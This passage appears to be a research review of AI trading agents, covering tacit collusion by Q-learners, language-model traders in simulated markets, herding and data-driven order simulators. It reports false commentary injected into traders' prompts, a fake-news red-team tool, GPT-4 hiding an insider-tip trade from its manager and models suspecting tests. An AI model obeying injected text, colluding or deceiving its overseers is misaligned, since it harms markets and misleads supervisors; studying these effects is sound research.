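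Several results support the distinction. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively in the noisy market, it made more money and the other did not respond. Making the speculators more patient increased their profits when noise was low, as expected if the threat of future punishment deters aggressive trading, but had little effect when noise was high. The learning rate mattered much more when noise was high, with profits of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale at the lowest rate tested and 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest.

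Better learning by both speculators would thus remove most of the excess profit, but each would gain from being the only one with a better algorithm. In the noisy market, each scored about 0.8 when both used a learning rate of 0.1, and about 0.2 when both used 0.001. When only one used the lower rate, it scored 1.2 and the other scored 0.1. Dou and colleagues also tested speculators that chose their own learning rates and found that they could settle on crude ones. Real firms probably would not do the same, since a newcomer with a better algorithm could profit at their expense.

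In both kinds of market, prices reflected less of what the speculators knew, and liquidity fell. But the remedies differ, because a regulator might disrupt punishment by making rivals' trades harder to infer, but that would do nothing about traders who have simply learned badly.

### Pushing a price up together

The speculators in that study react to the last period but do not plan ahead. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes a follow-up with Dou and Ji that uses "coupled" Q-learning, a version that gives the algorithm some structure for anticipating how events will develop. The researchers also add trend followers.

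When the asset's value increased, the planning speculators bought enough to push the price above its new value. The trend followers bought into the rise, and the speculators then unwound their positions as the price came back down, making money from the exaggerated move in both directions. Neither competing speculators nor the simpler Q-learners behaved this way.

Each speculator in such a scheme could do better by selling slightly before the other, while the price is still high. Goldstein reports that the mechanism deterring this resembles the price-triggered punishment described above but is more complex. The speculators needed no communication, which is a problem for regulators because they have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before treating behaviour as collusion.

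For someone testing a new AI agent, the study is best read as showing what planning algorithms can do to traders who don't learn. Its trend followers have fixed rules and keep losing money to the speculators. If they could switch strategies, as in the models of Brock and Hommes, their losses might lead them to abandon trend following, which the speculators' scheme depends on.

### Whether anyone enforces the cartel

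High profits can result from either punishment or failed learning. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) therefore test for enforcement directly, using a version of the paired run. They copy a market while it is running, including all the random numbers still to come, and force one trader in the copy to deviate for one period. They count the other trader's response as enforcement if it is aggressive enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

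They applied this test to Q-learners and small language models in a trading market similar to Dou and colleagues', and in a game where two firms set prices. They trained the language models with a reinforcement learning method that runs a group of sessions under the same random conditions, then raises the probability of actions that earned more than the group's average.

In trading, the Q-learners had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel order sizes, which an observer could easily mistake for collusion. But when one trader was forced to deviate, the other never reacted, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit. Learners that optimized only for the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. Updating the table for orders that the trader had not placed removed the effect, which points to over-pruning. In a market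 with a tenth of the noise, Tran and Yu found that rivals responded, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

This mostly supports Dou and colleagues' account of noisy markets. It is weaker evidence against their account of quiet markets, because Tran and Yu's trading market, as they describe it, has no information-insensitive investors. Dou and colleagues' theory predicts that punishment fails without such investors.

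The language models show how misleading the profit scale can be. One model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to order exactly the number that its instructions gave as the asset's value. In a market with plenty of noise trading, two copies scored 1.18 on a scale of order sizes where 1 is the cartel, and earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. Yet neither copy responded to the other, and the model traded the same way when it was alone. By Tran and Yu's formula, the same rule would score about −1.7, far more aggressive than competition, in a market with half as much noise trading. The scores differ only because the benchmarks depend on the amount of noise trading.

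The pricing game shows how much a learned strategy depends on the other trader during training. Here are the main results for the same small model:

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit against its own copy | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | Close to competitive | None |
| A rival that copies its last price | To keep its price high | 1.5 times competitive | None |
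| A rival that often undercuts it | To keep its price high and match cuts | 1.5 times competitive | Matches the cut |

The profits in the table come from one training run of each kind. Prices and profits look the same in the last two rows, but only the model that had faced a cheating rival could enforce them. Even then, a 10% price cut was unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable. A price war would have deterred the cheating rival, but no language model discovered this unaided, because the models almost never tried one. Q-learners, which had 30 times as much experience, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs.

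None of the trading models punished a rival unless instructed to, whether or not they had been trained with reinforcement learning. However, Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, for about 100,000 periods, and larger models may well try a wider range of strategies. So the result is more useful as a warning about how to recognise collusion than as reassurance that language models won't collude.

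### Learners in more detailed markets

The markets described so far have one price per period and a market maker that follows a formula. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) extends the ABIDES simulator so that several traders can learn in it at once. ABIDES normally processes events one at a time, so one learner might see the result of another's order before choosing its own. The new version pauses the simulation, shows all the learners their information, collects their decisions and then continues. Market makers still see the total order before they set their quotes.

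The learners are an informed trader, a buyer who needs 1,000 shares within 20 periods, and up to 20 market makers. Each trains a neural network with proximal policy optimisation, a method that changes the network in small steps towards actions that earned more than expected. The researchers first checked whether prices approached the asset's true value. With 20 market makers and simple linear trading rules, the gap between price and value halved every two to four periods. Allowing the learners more flexible rules made the market less like the theory, because the gap then took at least 12 periods to halve, and in one setting it grew.

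They then compared ways of completing the purchase. The standard approach calculates the cheapest schedule by assuming that each share bought moves the price by a known amount. Against market makers that had learned linear rules, this schedule cost more than buying equal amounts each period in all 12 settings. A buyer that had trained alongside the market makers often did badly too. In one setting, it paid the highest price the simulation permits, 15.4% above the opening price, while buying equal amounts cost 17.8% less than the opening price.

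The researchers also held everyone else's strategy fixed and retrained only the buyer. This reduced its costs in 16 of the 22 settings where a comparison was possible. A test against opponents that have stopped learning can therefore make an agent look better than it would against opponents that keep adapting.

The market makers' reward casts some doubt on these costs. It equals the quantity they trade times the difference between their own quote and the average price. For example, if two market makers receive an order to buy 100 shares, and one raises the price by £2 while the other raises it by £1, the first gets a third of the order and gains £22, while the second loses £22. The reward therefore favours the worse quote and ignores the asset's true value. Real market makers who quoted worse prices would usually lose business to competitors. Some of the apparent exploitation of the buyer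 may come from this reward, not from anything specific to learning.

Cheridito and colleagues' criterion is that training settles down and gives similar results in repeated runs. They do not claim to have found a Nash equilibrium. Meeting the criterion only means that the algorithm has stopped finding improvements among similar strategies, and a very different strategy might still earn more.

Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie (2023), in *Many learning agents interacting with an agent-based market model*, added several learning traders, each with an order to complete, to an order-book market whose other participants followed simple fixed rules. The learners brought the simulated stylised facts closer to real data, although the market was still less complex than real ones. The learners can adapt to each other, but the background traders still react by fixed rules.

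*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) also makes the market more realistic, by estimating investors' demand from the reported holdings of US institutions between 1982 and 2021. It then simulates the shares of ten real companies. One, two or five learners each divide their money between one share and a safe asset. The learners use neural networks instead of tables, so they can choose any proportion. The paper compares them with rational traders who know exactly how the market works.

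The learners correctly bought more when expected returns were higher and less when their own trades would move the price more. But they became too aggressive when there were several of them. With total wealth fixed at 10% of the company's value, moving from one trader to five raised the rational traders' average investment in the share by 8 percentage points and the learners' by 21.

Gufler and colleagues attribute this to the noise that learners create for each other. While one trader experiments, its random orders move the price, and the others can't tell these movements from the effects of their own trades. The learners still made the market more efficient and liquid, but less than rational traders would have. Collusion cannot explain the result, because the learners see nothing that depends on past trades, so they could not punish anyone.

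Over-pruning made Dou and colleagues' learners too cautious, but these learners were too aggressive. Poor learning therefore doesn't have one predictable effect on a market, and a modeller who assumes that AI traders will generally compete less could find that they compete more.

### Training time, coarse choices and tuning

Dou and colleagues' learning algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to converge. With one-second periods, that would take between three and about 8,500 years of trading days. With one-millisecond periods, it would take between six hours and eight and a half years of trading time. A firm would presumably do most of the training in a simulator, but then its agent would learn to respond to the simulator's version of its rivals. If two firms trained their agents separately, the agents might not reproduce behaviour that emerged when both algorithms learned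 together.

The speculators could also choose from only 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one (290 to 410 shares in the example with 300 and 400). Two traders who picked at random from these sizes would score about 0.68 on the profit scale, not far below the learners' 0.75, so a high score alone is weak evidence of collusion. The case for punishment in quiet markets rests on two results that random choice would not explain: the forced deviations, and the fall in profits to zero when the speculators could no longer see the last price.

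Average scores in the quiet market also varied with the learning settings, from 0.2 to 0.8 across 16 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration. Dou and colleagues consider the effect robust because it was positive in every combination. That is a reasonable basis for saying collusion can happen, but a fourfold range is too wide to be much use for predicting how much a particular agent would raise its rivals' profits or widen a spread.

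### Whether the results carry over to real markets

Economists who run laboratory experiments have to worry about whether people behave the same way outside the laboratory (external validity). Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents, since they do not distinguish an experiment from a real market. Researchers can also repeat the experiments as often as they like, at little cost. Goldstein concludes that the results are quite credible as evidence about real markets.

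The argument holds for a Q-learner with a given table. It will choose the same action in the same situation wherever it runs, and it won't behave better because a researcher is watching. But the researcher needs to know which table a real trader would have, and that depends on where it learned. In Dou and colleagues' study, the same algorithm learned to punish in a quiet market and to avoid aggressive orders in a noisy one. In Tran and Yu's, the same model learned three different strategies from three different rivals.

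Language models can also behave differently in economically identical markets, depending on how the market is described to them. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the prices in the pricing game by ten, the model that had trained against its own copy kept roughly the same absolute markup, which was far too small at the new scale. When they added an irrelevant reference price to the instructions, 12 of 19 trained versions adopted it in place of the price they had learned.

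Experiments with learning algorithms therefore avoid one source of doubt about human experiments, but their results depend heavily on the simulated market. A firm testing its own agent can run the exact program it plans to deploy. It still has to guess which algorithms its rivals use and how they trained them. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms.

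## Markets of language-model traders

A Q-learner starts with no knowledge and may need millions of trades to find a strategy. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a great deal of writing about markets before it places its first order. A researcher can describe a trader in one sentence and have the model act as that trader immediately.

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human investors, whose habits are hard to write down as rules. Others want to know how AI trading agents built on language models will behave. Evidence that a model suits one of these uses doesn't show that it suits the other. In a laboratory market where people usually produce price bubbles, Google's Gemini-3-Flash forecast the correct value in every period. This makes it a poor stand-in for people, but the result is good evidence of how Gemini-3-Flash behaves in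 that market. A model that produced human-like bubbles would be a better stand-in, but its behavior would be little evidence of how an agent behaves if a firm has built it on a different model and given it its own instructions and risk limits.

### From a prompt to an order

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, describes an open-source market in which language models trade a share through an order book. For a trader with the role of speculator, a round goes roughly as follows:

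1. The program sends the model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction. The speculator's is a single sentence telling it to profit from market inefficiencies.
2. The program adds the state of the market, such as current and past prices and dividends.
3. The model estimates a value. With an expected dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5%, the share is worth 1.40/0.05 = $28. The price is $29, and the model expects it to stay there.
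4. The model returns its decision in a fixed format that the trading program can read: a limit order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. It also gives its reasons in words.
5. The exchange checks that the trader has enough shares and puts the order in the book.

Language models answer too slowly to trade continuously, so the market runs in rounds. In each round, the program shuffles the traders' submissions, stores the new limit orders, matches market orders with one another and sends any unmatched market orders to the order book. An order can therefore use up waiting orders, as on a real exchange, but the simulation cannot show what happens when one trader is faster than another.

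Lopez-Lira found that language models could act as value investors, trend followers or market makers when told to, and that they kept to these roles even when they lost money. He concludes that the models follow instructions rather than inherently maximising profit. Such traders react to a newcomer by following rules written in English instead of code. Firms that write similar instructions could end up with agents that trade alike.

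### Language models as stand-ins for investors

A modeller might want a language model to simulate loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, because people measure losses from different reference points in different situations. Suppose an investor buys a share at $300, and it rises to $400 and then falls to $350. The investor has gained $50 relative to the purchase price but lost $50 relative to the peak. A fixed rule has to specify which comparison matters.

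Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, let a language model decide only whether to buy or sell. Ordinary rules set the price and size of the order, because language models are unreliable at numerical reasoning. The prompt listed the trader's holdings, unrealised gain and past trades, and the highest and lowest prices so far. Real shares tend to have lower returns after their price has come close to its all-time high. A simulated market of 1,000 traders reproduced this pattern when some of the traders were these hybrids, but not when all of them were rule-based. However, the researchers gave the hybrids larger orders than the other traders to amplify their influence, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is.

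*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 investors, each run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and based on the profiles and transactions of users of a Chinese investment site. The investors read real news, trade once a day and discuss shares on a simulated social network. Their market reproduced several stylised facts. Its kurtosis was 5.24, compared with 7.26 in real data, 4.47 and 4.99 in two rule-based models, and 3 for a bell curve. When the researchers removed the variety among the investors by giving them all the same strategies and biases, the correlation between the simulated and real share indices fell from 0.77 to −0.61.

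The 0.77 is less impressive because the investors received real news and stock data from the period. GPT-4o may also have known what happened next, since the simulation covers 2023 and OpenAI released the model in 2024. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes research in which models recalled exact index levels from before their training cutoff, even when told not to use them.

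Yang and colleagues also replaced normal news with negative rumours, which they sent to the best-connected investors. Average valuations fell by 27.5%, and the ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.50 to 1.00. Prices then dropped, whereas they stayed stable with normal news. This is a plausible picture of how a rumour spreads, but the researchers don't compare the size of the response with how strongly real investors react to a rumour.

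People also trade less on their stated expectations than language models do. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that models traded strongly on their own price forecasts. Earlier research on human investors found only a weak link between expectations and trades, perhaps because people are inattentive, hesitant or put off by trading costs. A simulated market that uses language models in place of people could therefore turn changes of opinion into orders too quickly.

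### Whether a model keeps to its assigned character

A language model told to follow the crowd may not do so. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested how far such instructions affect a trader's choice of style. Each of 32 traders started out trading either on company accounts or on price patterns, and could switch styles every ten trading days.

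The researchers combined four personality instructions so that half of the traders received each one:

- avoid accepting losses;
- follow the majority;
- respond to differences in profit between the two styles;
- respond to gaps between price and value.

They then compared traders with and without each instruction, using four language models. The loss-aversion instruction had a statistically significant effect in all four. The instruction to follow the majority had a significant effect only in Qwen, and the instruction about profits only in GPT-4o mini. The instruction about mispricing had no significant effect in any model. With 16 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance, so the isolated results in Qwen and GPT-4o mini are weak evidence.

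A high score for loss aversion may only show that a trader rarely switches style. The score rises when a trader keeps its style after its returns have dropped, but it has no penalty for keeping the style at other times, so a trader that never switched would also score well.

These results are compatible with Lopez-Lira's. A specific role, such as market maker, may be easier for a language model to follow than a general disposition that should affect only occasional decisions. Li and colleagues' traders also bought and sold at recorded 2024 prices, so the study cannot show how they would respond to prices that their own orders had moved.

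### Bubbles with and without people

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 language models an experiment that Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of a share for 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The price depends on the forecasts:

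price = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 98.1 if everyone forecasts 100, so optimistic forecasts are largely self-fulfilling. Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for accurate forecasts and nothing if they are wrong by more than 7. They don't know the price equation and cannot see one another's forecasts.

The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows results for human groups and some of the models, with each model in a market with five copies of itself. Peak overpricing is the most the price rose above the fundamental value, as a multiple of that value, so 12 means the price peaked at about 13 times the fundamental value.

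| Participants | Runs with a bubble | Peak overpricing | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 12.2 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 14.3 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 12.5 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 6.1 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.1 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0.0 | – | – |

Five models formed bubbles, and three forecast values at or near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasters were biased. Saxena and colleagues report that Henning and colleagues (2025) found older models less prone to bubbles than people. That finding now seems specific to particular models. As a stand-in for human traders, Qwen3-14B produces bubbles of roughly the right size, but they grow in less than half the time that human bubbles take and burst much more slowly.

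To form a bubble, a model had to be capable enough to extrapolate a trend, but the most capable models tended to calculate the fundamental value and forecast that instead. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning.

When Saxena and colleagues mixed six different language models in one market, the outcome became unpredictable. Only two of the models formed bubbles on their own, but the mixed market produced a bubble in 52% of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. With only five runs, the estimate of that frequency would have had a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Most published studies of language-model markets use few runs, so rare or irregular instability is easy to miss.

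Ouyang and Sui used a different market, in which traders submit orders to an auction for a share worth 14. With 20 copies of the same model, the typical pricing error ranged from almost nothing with DeepSeek V3 to about 11 with Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost exactly right, so a model update could stop a trader from feeding bubbles. In some markets with two models, the more rational one reduced the mispricing, but in others prices were about as wrong as with the bubble-prone model alone.

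Across the models, a recent price rise of 10% raised the forecast return for the current period by about 1.2 percentage points, and the forecast over ten further periods by about 6. Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning shares and keep losing ones, but the evidence for it is weaker, because their test sets the purchase price of the traders' initial shares at the fundamental value of 14. A "winning" share is therefore often an overpriced one, which a sensible value trader would sell. Controlling for the traders' price forecasts didn't remove the effect, but that only partly answers the objection.

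Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompts. Instructions to chase momentum enlarged the bubbles, and instructions to concentrate on fundamental value shrank them. They suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. But every trader in their market received the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only some firms complied.

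### One different trader in a market

In a further experiment, Saxena and colleagues came closer to testing a newcomer by replacing one of six Qwen3-14B traders with GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash. Each of these models had forecast at or near the fundamental value when trading only with copies of itself. If five traders forecast 100 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 91.7. The sixth trader would miss by more than 30 and earn nothing, even though it had estimated the fundamental value correctly.

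Both models started with forecasts of 60 and then abandoned them to follow the trend, but they had different effects on the market:

| Market | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half of peak | Sixth trader's earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B traders | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Five, plus GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |
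| Five, plus Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from trading on fundamental value to following the trend, which slowed the bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash wrote explicit predictions of what the other traders would forecast and traded on them. It earned much more, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper.

This is a strategic reaction, since both models changed their forecasting method because of the traders around them. The models in Lopez-Lira's market had fixed roles, and the difference probably comes from the instructions. Lopez-Lira told models which strategy to use, while Saxena and colleagues told them how they would be paid and let them choose. When a tester simulates rival firms' agents, whether the prompts specify a method or a goal therefore largely determines whether the rivals can react strategically.

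However, the experiment mainly shows the newcomer adapting to the market, and doesn't establish that the Qwen traders changed their methods in response. Gemini-3-Flash also sometimes referred to the price equation, which the prompt did not contain. It had apparently learned about the original experiment during training, an advantage it might not have in an unfamiliar market.

### Errors that do not average out

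When many traders make unrelated mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out, but traders whose language models have learned similar habits from similar data may all be wrong in the same direction. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this risk in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

The study gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. It averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. It then estimated how each model's trades depended on the gap between price and value and subtracted that part. The remainder reflects how the model responded to everything else. The study then calculated the correlation between these remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

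Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' ratings of chatbots. Test scores and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs. With user ratings in place of test scores, the figure was 47%. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. If that is right, firms cannot get much diversity just by buying models from different suppliers.

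To see why correlation matters, suppose that each of *N* traders has an error with variance *s*², and that the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of their average error contains *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*², all divided by *N*². This simplifies to

Var(average error) = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *rs*².

The first term shrinks as more traders join. The second stays the same however many there are. Ross and colleagues estimated a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor, *rs*², of 0.010, which implies that *r* is about 0.48:

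| Number of traders | Variance if errors are independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Even an unlimited number of these traders would have an average error as large as that of about two independent traders.

The correlation is easier to accept than its explanation. The remainders aren't necessarily errors, because a trader may have good reason to respond to an analyst's view or a recent trend. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower their correlation with any other model. The sample is effectively smaller than 21 pairs because each of the seven models appears in six of them, but ordinary significance tests treat the pairs as independent.

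### When all the traders read the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues then put language models in a simulated market. The fundamental value begins at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and falls to 90 after two-thirds. The traders see the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy signal of the value. The price follows a formula:

*P*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>t−1</sub> + *δ* × (shares bought − shares sold)/*N*,

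where *N* is the number of traders and *δ* sets how strongly their orders move the price.

Each market contained noise traders and copies of a single language model. The tracking error, which is the average gap between price and value, fell steadily as language-model traders replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking matched how strongly each model traded on a given gap.

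This result is useful but unsurprising, because replacing noise traders with almost any trader that responds to a fair-value signal should bring the price closer to fair value. The simple value traders of older models would probably have the same effect. The study doesn't include them, so it cannot show whether language models add anything beyond what those traders would.

In the next experiment, every trader received eight comments each round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting, and the models still tracked the value better than noise traders. In the other, all eight contained the claim that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to use the lower figure. If the signal is 120, a trader who accepts this values the asset at 92 to 96, so at a price of 100 it sells when it should buy.

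With the false commentary, tracking error rose as language models replaced noise traders. In markets without noise traders, it was five to seven times as high as in a market of noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value was 54% for Haiku, 68% for Gemini and 42% for Sonnet, compared with 100% for all three with neutral commentary.

Several features of the design probably make the damage larger than it would be in a real market:

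- The commentary told the traders what to do as well as giving them false information. The experiment therefore partly measures obedience. In a test that Ren and colleagues describe, a program called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and refined it according to an agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed its trade.
- Nobody in the market could correct the price. Real value investors who doubted the commentary would buy the underpriced shares, but here the only other traders were noise traders.
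- The price rule has no order book. A wave of selling moves the price by an amount that the researchers chose, and the market maker keeps the same percentage spread throughout.

The researchers also ran each condition only three times with the commentary and five times without it. The increase is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

The market experiment tests the effect of a shared source of information, not the effect of similar models. Each market used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have been safer. A rule-based program that followed the same commentary would have failed in the same way. The title's claim that better models can create riskier systems therefore combines two separate findings, that more capable models respond more alike and that traders who act on the same false information damage prices. Three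 models are too few to show that greater capability makes the market damage worse.

### Why findings on herding conflict

Studies disagree about whether language models herd, partly because they use the word for different things:

| Study | What the traders could follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve experiments | Other participants, instead of their own information | Less herding than among people |
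| *Fin-Bias* | An analyst's rating in a report | Models largely copied it, even when it was fake |
| Li and colleagues | The more popular trading style | An instruction to follow it worked in one model of four |
| Saxena and colleagues | Past prices | Two models abandoned fundamental value for the trend |
| Ross and colleagues | Nothing from other traders in the 64 scenarios | Capable models still responded alike |

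Ren and colleagues' survey presents the Federal Reserve experiments and *Fin-Bias* as conflicting evidence. In the Federal Reserve experiments, published as *Taming the Animal Spirits*, the models relied mostly on their own information. An analyst's rating differs from other traders' actions because it looks like expert advice in the prompt, so a model may accept the rating even if it discounts what other traders do.

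These markets also reward traders differently. In Saxena and colleagues' market, a trader earns more when its forecast is close to what the others expect, so following the trend can be rational. If a trader's reward depends only on what the asset is worth, copying others who are wrong costs it money.

The more basic difference is whether traders act alike because they copy one another or because they respond to a common cause. If 100 agents never observed one another but ran on similar models and read the same news, a test for imitation would find no herding, yet they might all sell in the same minute. The Federal Reserve result is therefore reassuring about imitation but not about correlated trading. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied market-level measures of herding to AI agents trading in a live market.

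### Whether the behaviour carries over to real trading

Recent frontier models often suspect that they are in a test, and they may trade differently when they do. This casts doubt, for language models, on Goldstein's argument that AI agents do not distinguish an experiment from a real market. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Ouyang and Sui report measuring whether their models suspected a test. Saxena and colleagues come closest, by checking whether models recognised the 2008 experiment.

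When asked directly, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the experiment and its main result. None correctly stated how high the bubbles had been or reproduced the human results exactly. Qwen3-14B, the model most similar to people, showed no sign of recognising the experiment. Saxena and colleagues reasonably conclude that memory does not explain their main results. But a model could suspect that it is being tested without recognising the experiment, and vice versa.

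Language models also make paired runs harder to interpret, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Ren and colleagues cite tests of financial agents in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. Some of the difference between two paired runs will come from the models' randomness, so the tester needs more pairs to detect the newcomer's effect.

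Ouyang and Sui found that the models' written reasons predicted their forecasts and orders. The reasons are therefore useful for describing the models' behaviour, but this finding does not prove that the reasons caused it. In one experiment in Ren and colleagues' survey, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

### The central banks' simulation

Supervisors have begun to build their own language-model markets. In April 2026, Breeden cited the Bank of England's simulations in reply to criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

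The Bank's concern has since broadened beyond herding to how agents at different institutions might interact, which its Financial Policy Committee considered in November (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The same month, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

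Project Logos, the Bank's joint project with BIS and the Bundesbank, began on 4 June 2026 and addresses herding most directly. Its language models will act as portfolio managers, which suits their speed better than high-frequency trading would, but it also means the project may reveal little about reactions within seconds. Besides the comparison with rule-based managers, BIS lists four aims:

- observe how the agents behave in a market;

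- identify what makes their behaviour correlated;
- examine whether they amplify shocks under stress and uncertainty;
- explore interventions that change their behaviour.

Ross and colleagues' study compared language models only with noise traders, an important gap that the comparison with rule-based agents could fill. If simple value investors crashed the market as often as language models after the same false news, the main problem would be the shared news. If only the language models crashed it, supervisors would have more reason to worry about the models themselves.

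BIS plans to publish the simulation's core design, a framework for experiments, and observations and measures of the agents' behaviour. BIS (2026) lists the project as ongoing, and no results appear to be public yet.

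## Simulators trained on recorded orders

In the markets described so far, someone has to specify the traders by writing their rules, setting their rewards or prompting a language model. A neural network can instead learn from recorded orders which order tends to come next in a given state of the market, and then stand in for all the background traders at once. Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*, call such a network a "world agent". They don't model traders separately because individual strategies can't be learned from public order data, which is anonymous.

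### One step of the loop

The world agent produces one order at a time, roughly as follows:

1. The program summarises the market in a few numbers, such as the spread, the quantity waiting, the share of it that consists of bids, the recent price change and the balance between recent purchases and sales.
2. The network combines these with random numbers and produces an order. This can be a market order, a new limit order, or a change to or cancellation of an old one. The network gives a limit order's price as a distance from the best bid or ask.
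3. The simulated exchange matches the order and updates the book.
4. The program draws a random waiting time and returns to step 1.

The trader being tested sends its orders to the same exchange, so those orders change the next summary. In the invented order book from the first section, the 300-share sale lowers the best bid from £10.00 to £9.97. If the network then produces a bid one penny below the best, that bid is priced at £9.96 instead of £9.99.

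The summary can also mislead the network. The sale uses up the small bids, leaving bids for 400 shares at the new best bid and offers of 100 at the best ask. Bids rise from 50% to 80% of the quantity at the best prices, a change that often precedes a price rise in real markets, but they fall from 54% to 40% of the quantity in the whole book. Whether the simulated price recovers may depend on which share the network has learned to rely on.

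### Larger models

Later systems are trained on the sequence of orders itself. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft simulator that predicts the next order much as a language model predicts the next word. The simulator classifies each order by type (three types), price (32 bands), size (32 bands) and time since the last order (16 bands), which gives a vocabulary of 49,152 possible orders. The training data contained 16 billion orders for 500 heavily traded Chinese shares from 2017 to 2023. Performance kept improving as the researchers enlarged the order-prediction network from 2 million to 1.02 billion parameters.

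A second network predicts the pattern of orders over the next minute. If the user requests a scenario, MarS generates several possible minutes and keeps the one that best matches it. This raised the correlation between the simulated price path and the requested one from 0.23 to 0.47, but the correlation fell to 0.33 when the simulator also had to respond to individual orders. Testing an AI agent in a scripted crash is therefore likely to hide some of the agent's effect.

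*MarketGPT* (Wheeler and Varner, 2024) describes a similar order generator, which kept producing realistic order flow after the real orders it started from had dropped out of its memory. *FlowLOB* (2026) generates sequences of whole order books instead of orders, using data on eight Hong Kong securities. This suits generating scenarios, but it probably leaves less room for a trader being tested to act between one order and the next.

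*LOB-Bench* compared five generators on Alphabet and Intel shares. The best was LOBS5, a network with 35 million parameters trained on orders from 2022. The world agent did worse on almost every measure, but it had only three days of training data. A classifier could still tell generated Alphabet data from real data fairly well, scoring 0.83, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

All the generators became less realistic the longer they ran, because each small error becomes part of the input for the next order. *LOB-Bench* also measured how prices moved after each type of order. The average gap between the generated and real price curves was 2.45 for LOBS5 and 126 for RWKV-6, a larger network whose errors built up faster. These curves show correlations, so a generator can match them and still respond wrongly to an order from outside the simulation.

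### How generated prices respond to a large order

Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, distinguish "realism in isolation" (how closely a generator's output resembles real data when nobody else trades) from "interactive realism" (how well it responds when somebody does). In paired runs, they tested how a version of the world agent responded to a buyer that accounted for 70% of trading volume over five minutes. The price rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and later fell back until about two-thirds of the peak increase remained. Studies of large real orders have found a similar pattern. In replay, the price rose further than with the world agent and then quickly returned to its recorded path.

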